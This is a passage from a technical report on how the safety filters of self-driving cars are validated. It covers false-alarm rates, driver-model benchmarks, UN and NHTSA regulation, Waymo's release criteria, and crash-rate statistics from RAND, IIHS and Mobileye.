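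A search like this is mainly useful for finding faults that engineers can fix. It can't provide a failure rate, because it concentrates on situations where failures are likely. Fremont and colleagues describe another case in which a search found that a learned system for steering aircraft along taxiways performed badly at certain times of day. Retraining it on a data set of the same size, but with better coverage of those times, removed the fault.

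### From the track to the whole fleet

Track tests reveal physical problems that a simulator may model incorrectly, such as slow brakes, worn tyres or a sensor blinded by glare. The tests are slow and expensive, so a team might manage only dozens or hundreds of runs. By the rule of three, even 300 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. Track tests are therefore most useful for checking the simulator and repeating the worst cases found in simulation.

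The team can next run the filter silently in cars that already carry passengers. The filter receives live data and logs what it would have done, but has no control over the car. Autoware's planning validator does roughly this by default. Silent running exposes the filter to real weather, dirt and sensor noise. It also lets the team directly estimate the false alarm rate. For example, 3,000 miles without a false alarm support a rate below one per 1,000 miles.

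Missed interventions take much longer to measure. Showing that a filter catches at least 99% of real dangers requires about 300 of them without a miss. If one arises every 10,000 miles, the test takes 3 million miles of silent driving. Someone also has to decide which events were real dangers, which is hard when the planner or another driver resolved them. Like replay, silent running can't show how people would react to the filter's braking, because the filter never brakes.

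Only a release tests how real people react to the software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo limits the danger of a release. The company can delay driving in difficult conditions such as dense fog, send the new software to a few cars first, cap the miles the fleet may drive, and allow more of those miles in cities where it is more confident. Monitoring after release shows whether performance meets the measures used to approve the software, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

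A staged release is good at catching common faults, but it can easily miss a fault that depends on a rare encounter, because a small fleet has few such encounters. When Waymo's first known school-bus violation occurred, most of its fleet already had the prediction software behind the violations.

That case also shows why a software change requires retesting even if the filter is unchanged. The 50 passes, the silent miles and the track runs are evidence about only one combination of planner, perception and filter. A new planner may bring the car into situations that the old one avoided, and new perception software may make different errors in the same situation. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes repeating the full readiness review for safety-relevant updates, new areas and new vehicles. Because collecting all the evidence again each time would be impractical, Waymo also uses data from earlier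 releases that it judges still relevant to how the car behaves.

### When most interventions are false

Suppose a real need for the filter arises once per 10,000 miles, the filter catches 99% of these cases, and it raises one false alarm per 1,000 miles. Over 10,000 miles it makes 0.99 warranted interventions on average and 10 false ones. The share that is warranted is

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 10} \approx 9\%.$$

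A filter that catches 99% of dangers is therefore wrong ten times out of eleven when it acts. The table shows how this changes with each of the assumptions:

| Real need arises every | Filter catches | False alarm every | Warranted interventions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 miles | 99% | 1,000 miles | 9% |
| 10,000 miles | 99.9% | 1,000 miles | 9% |
| 10,000 miles | 99% | 10,000 miles | 50% |
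| 100,000 miles | 99% | 1,000 miles | 1% |

Catching more of the real dangers hardly changes the share of overrides that are needed. Making the planner ten times safer lowers that share to 1%, because the number of false alarms stays the same while most of the real dangers disappear. A filter that was useful with an early planner may therefore need much stricter limits on false alarms once the planner is good.

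A limit of one unnecessary intervention per 1,000 miles is hard to meet. On the worst of Pek and Althoff's drives, their filter would have intervened unnecessarily at least seven times in about 11 miles. But if a fleet gives half a million rides a week, averaging five miles each, one per 1,000 miles still means 2,500 unnecessary interventions a week.

If a filter brakes needlessly ten times for every time it is needed, whether it is acceptable depends on how often the false alarms hurt someone. If every real need would otherwise end in a crash, and one false alarm in ten leads to a rear-end collision, the filter causes about as many crashes as it prevents. If only one false alarm in 1,000 does, it prevents about 100 crashes for each one it causes. Severity matters too. Being hit from behind in a car is usually less dangerous than being hit as a pedestrian, but a motorcyclist who runs into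 a braking car may be badly hurt.

There is some evidence of real harm, including the injuries in Zoox's hard-braking collisions, but not enough to estimate that figure. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article on automatic emergency braking, describes an investigation into Freightliner trucks that began in May 2023, with 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle present. Some trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. Truckers have also blamed overpass shadows and guardrails in bends for false activations. The complaints are only a count, with no injuries listed and no mileage to compare them with.

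Better measures of danger would help, but the simple ones are not accurate enough to use alone. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of such measures on a database of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that the measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. But normal driving is so much more common than crashes that if a filter acted on this measure alone, most of its braking would be unnecessary.

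### Could a good driver have avoided the crash?

Some simulated crashes are unavoidable, so a test needs a way to distinguish them from failures of the filter. Both RSS and models of human drivers can serve as benchmarks, but they can give different results when another vehicle cuts in.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, includes a model of an attentive human driver for use in testing. The driver notices a car cutting in once it has drifted 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) over 0.6 seconds. At 25 m/s, with the other car holding 20 m/s, the modelled driver can avoid a crash if the gap is at least 9 metres when the drift becomes noticeable.

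RSS requires a gap of 32 metres at these speeds, assuming a response time of half a second, possible acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking at 8 m/s² for both cars. The gap is larger because RSS allows for the other car making an emergency stop straight after cutting in, whereas the human-driver calculation assumes that it keeps going.

If the other car cuts in 15 metres ahead, it has broken the RSS rule against reckless cut-ins and would normally be responsible for a crash under RSS. The human-driver model classes the same crash as avoidable, so a self-driving car that hits the other one fails the test. RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash that others cause if it can, and a driver model is useful because it gives numerical criteria for which crashes are avoidable.

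The RSS distance is the gap a car should restore after a cut-in, but a filter that braked hard whenever a car cut in less than 32 metres ahead would do so constantly in busy traffic. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed another model for Regulation 157, the fuzzy safety model, in which the driver brakes gently at first and harder as the danger grows. This is closer to how people handle cut-ins, and the model is a better standard for judging whether a filter intervened too late or too violently.

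Any such model can also set the standard too low. A car that reacts faster than a human could avoid crashes that the attentive driver can't, but its developer has no reason to make it do so if the test excuses every crash below 9 metres.

### Standards and regulations in late 2026

Two standards guide how developers should reason about safety, though neither sets a maximum failure rate. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when a system works as designed, as Uber's did in Tempe. Developers have to reduce the risk in situations they know trigger dangerous behaviour and look for others they don't know about. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and its operation, but lets the developer choose the design and tests. A team whose filter had five rules and passed 50 test scenarios would fall well short of both standards,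 mostly because it couldn't explain why those 50 scenarios were enough.

The UN's new rules for driverless cars similarly rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs of a March 2026 meeting. The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers explain how they define the competent and careful human driver that the car has to match, with no approach presumed better than the others. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement with different benchmarks.

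The regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), member countries have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. A UN official expects this in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, though UN News reported in June that it would take effect in about a month. Countries in the treaty that covers No. 185 recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong to a second treaty, which has the same technical rules but no mutual recognition, and each is expected to start its own process of adopting the rules, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

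Some details of the text still need work. In September 2026 Britain submitted a list of mismatches, including requirements with no specific assessment method and assessments with no corresponding requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan has asked to discuss end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to inspect, reproduce or trace after a crash.

NHTSA plans a performance standard that would work more like a driving test. It began work on the standard on 10 March 2026, and by law the standard must be practicable and objective and must meet a safety need (NHTSA, *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, 2026). The agency's head told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes, and that he wants the requirements finished before President Trump's term ends (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in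 Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

The federal regulatory agenda lists that work at the early "prerule" stage, with a first request for comments scheduled for October 2026. NHTSA expects to identify a set of driving skills and repeatable tests for each. Separately, it is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on work zones, emergency responders and safety cases. It has invited comments on the guidance until July 2027.

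Objective tests have a clear advantage over safety cases, because a regulator can repeat them and a company can't overturn a failure by argument. But a fixed, published list of tests has the same weakness as the 50 scenarios. Developers will tune their cars to pass it, and passing will then be weak evidence of how the cars handle other situations. NHTSA could reduce the problem by drawing speeds, distances and timings at random from published ranges, so that companies know the skill they must demonstrate but not the exact test.

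### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Favarò and colleagues, who work at Waymo, describe the twelve criteria that the company uses to decide whether to release new software. They form the main branches of its safety case, each with supporting claims beneath it. Suppose Waymo wanted to release a filter that brakes earlier when another car cuts in. The criteria would lead to questions like these:

| Criterion | Question about the new filter |
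|---|---|
| System safety | What hazards can earlier braking create, and how likely and severe are they? |
| Cybersecurity | Could an attacker trigger the braking or switch it off? |
| Verification and validation | Does the filter meet each written requirement? |
| Collision avoidance testing | In conflicts that others start, does the car do at least as well as an attentive human? |
| Predicted collision risk | How many collisions of each severity should Waymo expect per million miles? |
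| Impeded progress | Does the car slow or stop improperly more often, especially near fast roads? |
| Rules of the road | Does the car still obey traffic law? |
| Vulnerable road users | What happens if a motorcyclist is close behind? |
| High severity | How does the car do in situations that could cause serious injury, and are engineers still discovering new ones? |
| Conservative severity estimates | How much harm could each known bug plausibly cause? |
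| Risk management | Which risks are still above "very low", and who has approved the plan for them? |
| Field safety | Would monitoring catch a new problem soon enough to suspend service? |

The filter might well improve the collision avoidance score but worsen the score for impeded progress. No criterion automatically outranks the others, so people have to weigh them. The specialist responsible for each method reports on the release, a committee of senior leaders recommends a decision, and a safety board makes the decision. A separate team writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

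This is far more thorough than a list of passed scenarios, and it treats needless stopping as a safety problem in its own right. One weakness is that Waymo grades collision avoidance by groups of scenarios, so better results in some can offset worse results in others. If the new filter prevented ten crashes in a group but caused three that the old one would have avoided, the group's score could still rise. Reviewers have to examine those three individually, and the criteria on severe risks give them a reason to.

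Waymo sets the targets, runs the tests and approves the release. Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure, so outsiders can't tell how many improper stops Waymo accepts or how far its cars must outperform the human benchmark.

Waymo says it reviews safety-relevant updates in this way, yet its cars entered closed lanes again in autumn 2026, after the June update to its freeway software. Waymo may have underestimated the risk in its review, or it may have predicted a few such incidents and accepted them. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing its targets and predictions.

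## What millions of miles can and cannot show

Outsiders can measure Waymo's crashes per mile after a release, though they can't see its targets. Mobileye's researchers doubted that crash rates could ever establish safety, and Waymo has now driven enough miles to show where they were right.

### Why a clean record can mislead

Suppose a car has an accident with probability $p$ in each hour of driving. It might seem that $1/p$ hours without an accident would show that the true rate is lower. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* proves that this is not enough. If $p$ is below 0.1, the probability of driving that long without an accident is

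$$(1-p)^{1/p} \ge e^{-2} \approx 0.14.$$

The proof raises both sides of the inequality $1-p \ge e^{-2p}$ to the power $1/p$. When $p$ is very small, the probability of a perfect record is about 0.37. So more than a third of such cars would have a perfect record, and nobody could tell them from cars that never crash.

The paper puts the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving, or per 30 million miles at 30 mph. A company would have to drive more than 30 million miles to show that its cars are as safe as human drivers, and more than 30 billion to show that they are a thousand times safer. The paper also argues that any change to the planning software restarts the count, because one new line of code could introduce a new failure.

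A year earlier, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, had calculated how far cars must drive without a death to match human drivers. If $R$ is the probability of completing a mile without a fatality, the probability of completing $n$ such miles is $R^n$. For 95% confidence, this must equal 0.05. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so

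$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

RAND's figure is nine times Mobileye's 30 million miles. A factor of three comes from the benchmark, because Mobileye assumed about three fatal accidents per 100 million miles, roughly three times RAND's rate. The other factor of three comes from RAND's requirement of 95% confidence, as in the rule of three.

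Kalra and Paddock also pointed out that injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths in their figures, so a few million miles could be enough to compare injury rates.

### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's figure. These are its crash rates per million miles, counting all crashes regardless of fault:

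| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The injury rates correspond to about 183 crashes for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance.

Waymo builds the human benchmark from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, it raises the human injury rate to account for them. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

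Crashes can also be counted per collision or per vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one collision in 200 miles, but each car has had a crash in 100 miles. Robotaxi crashes are counted per vehicle, so human crashes must be too. Otherwise the robotaxi would look about twice as dangerous as it is.

Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower, instead of 82%.

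### An independent check

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. Companies have to report many scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They included the 22% of crashes where the answer was yes or doubtful.

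Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Their rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes, because the human rate is based on about 900,000. For injury crashes, Waymo's rate was 81% lower.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance, however, and the choice of benchmark can matter more. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study uses 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's gives most weight to the busy streets that its cars use. Waymo's approach is a closer match in principle, so the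 IIHS study may understate its advantage in the city. Waymo's injury crash rate there is 90% below the human benchmark in its own analysis and 76% below in the IIHS study, although the IIHS result rests on only five Waymo crashes.

Empty cars also affect the comparison, because they have nobody inside to injure. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crashes above a severity threshold across all operators and found that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers'. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. These percentages don't measure how often cars crash. Waymo points out that airbags also deploy in empty cars, and its crashes that deploy an airbag are down by as much as its injury crashes.

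Together, these analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on surface streets than the average driver. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not by itself make a car "safe". The result also applies only to Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates.

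### Too few miles to judge deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about one per 50 million. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as the average human-driven car, they would still have had a one-in-three chance of driving that far without a fatal crash.

At that rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo would need to have had at most one for the difference to be statistically significant. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths, and it reports deaths only in combination with serious injuries.

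That combined category contains about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 for the human benchmark. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. So at most about three of Waymo's crashes were fatal, excluding any for which it had not obtained a police report. This is encouraging, but the reduction in deaths could be smaller than the reduction in serious injuries.

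RAND's figure of 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths. After one death, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 435 million miles. At its average pace since the start of 2025, Waymo would take two centuries to reach Mobileye's figure of 30 billion miles, although Waymo's fleet is growing.

### What an average hides

A self-driving car might always mishandle a situation that it meets once per million miles, injuring someone one time in 20. Over 271 million miles, this fault would cause about 14 injury crashes. Fixing it would change Waymo's overall reduction only from 82% to 84%, so the fault would be hard to detect from the total, even though the injuries would be preventable.

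The average can hide a problem with new software in the same way. Waymo combines all its releases, and more than 80% of its miles date from after 2024. If a new release doubled the injury rate for 5 million miles, it would add only about three crashes to the existing 183. Most releases have a lot in common with the previous one, so Mobileye's researchers go too far in saying that every change restarts the count. But nobody can tell how much of the old evidence still applies without examining what changed.

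Safety results from existing routes may not apply to new ones. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and results in a new city could fall outside that range. The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes in 2026.

Those freeway incidents involved no reported collisions, so they would not appear in a crash total anyway. A crash total would also omit a car driving past a stopped school bus without hitting a child. Streetsblog lists robotaxis blocking emergency responders and bike lanes among other hazards that crash statistics miss. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance may harm the patient inside without hitting anyone.

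### How much of the result is due to the filter?

These comparisons cover the whole car, so they can't show whether Waymo's validation layer prevents most of the crashes its planner would otherwise cause, or almost none. The layer might also cause some crashes by braking needlessly.

Waymo's smallest clear reduction is in rear-end collisions. It had 88 with injuries, compared with 169 for the human benchmark. These collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those in the human benchmark.

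In the IIHS study's two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times. Their rate of being hit was 40% lower than that of human drivers, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. Needless braking may still have caused some of these crashes, since the rate shows only the net effect and other features of Waymo's driving could have prevented more crashes than the braking caused.

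To isolate the filter's contribution to safety, a company could start by logging every intervention, including the planner's proposal, the filter's command and what happened next. The company would then know how often the filter acts, but not how many crashes it prevents. Mobileye's researchers object similarly to counting disengagements, the times a human safety driver takes over. They argue that a low count may just mean the roads were easy, and that near-accidents may be a poor guide to the rare, difficult cases that end in real accidents.

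The company then runs counterfactual simulations, restarting each logged situation just before the intervention, once with the filter on and once with it off. If 60 of 1,000 situations end in a crash with the filter off and 5 do with it on, the filter prevented a net 55 simulated crashes. The company must also examine crashes in which the filter never acted, because a log of interventions doesn't include cases where the filter should have intervened but didn't.

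Waymo used a related method to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These simulations again test the whole system, so they would have to be rerun with the validation layer switched off to show how much that layer contributed.

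Such a test needs a simulator that is accurate for both versions. Mobileye's researchers show that a simulator may predict one planner's accident rate almost perfectly and still fail for another planner, whose odd manoeuvres confuse human drivers in ways the simulator doesn't model. Switching off the filter creates this problem, because the car will do things it never did on the road.

A simulator can also run continuous traffic instead of reconstructed scenes. *TeraSim* (2025) measured about one crash every 240 miles for Autoware's planning software, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. When crashes are this common, a few thousand simulated miles with and without a filter would be enough to detect a large effect. But the planner received the true positions of all objects, so this setup would miss failures in which a perception error also misleads the filter.

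A direct comparison on public roads would avoid these modelling problems, but it would cause avoidable injuries. Suppose a filter halves the rate of injury crashes, to Waymo's current level. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a company would have to drive about 35 million miles with the filter and another 35 million without it. Driving without it would cause about 24 extra injury crashes, which no responsible company would accept.

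Comparing two good versions of a filter during a staged release would be more acceptable, but the difference between them would be smaller. Detecting a 20% improvement would take about 420 million miles with each version. Logs and simulation are therefore the most practical evidence, and outsiders could judge them only if companies published their intervention rates and their checks on the simulator.

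### Can a proof replace the miles?

Intel's summary *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)*, published when Intel owned Mobileye, states that RSS can be verified "without millions of miles of driving". It argues that the model is proved correct, so testing only needs to check that the software matches it.

This is largely right for the decisions the model covers. To test the following-distance rule at every whole-number speed from 0 to 40 m/s for both cars, and at 100 different gaps, engineers would need 168,100 tests. A proof covers all those cases and the speeds and gaps between them.

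The proof can't show how often its assumptions are false. Suppose a car encounters an emergency stop by the vehicle ahead every 10,000 miles, and in one of every 1,000 such stops that vehicle brakes harder than RSS assumes. The assumption fails once every 10 million miles. Confirming that it fails no more often than this would take about 30 million miles without a failure. Ordinary cars with suitable sensors could collect these data as they drive, so a company wouldn't have to cover all those miles with its own robotaxis.

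Perception needs road data too. Mobileye's plan for validating its sensors relies on the sensing subsystems failing almost independently, and it still requires recordings of about 3 million miles at 30 mph, though this is far less than 30 billion.

RSS proofs are meant to show that a car won't cause crashes, while Waymo's crash totals also include those caused by others. A car could obey RSS perfectly and still be hit from behind more often than a car driven by a human.

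*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for combining the two kinds of evidence. Before road testing, engineers state how confident they are that the car meets a strict safety goal, which they might base on a verified safety layer, simulation and other tests. The method then uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that statement, so the engineers don't have to invent more detailed beliefs.

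Let $\theta$ be their prior confidence that the fatality rate is at most $\epsilon$, and let $p$ be the human rate. To become 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, they need about

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}\right)$$

miles without a death. With RAND's human rate and a goal of being 100 times safer, the distance depends heavily on $\theta$:

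| Prior confidence | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

A company with strong evidence before release can therefore drive about three-quarters fewer miles than RAND called for, though one with weak evidence may need to drive more. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers calls this more realistic than RAND's reasoning, because nobody would develop a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence beforehand.

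But the 90% must refer to the whole car, including its perception, its brakes and the assumptions in its model. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such a figure on the share of similar past systems, with similar proofs, that turned out to be free of safety faults. Driverless cars have little history of that kind. A proof that a filter obeys RSS is a good reason to raise $\theta$, but it can't justify 90% if the car might fail to detect a pedestrian.
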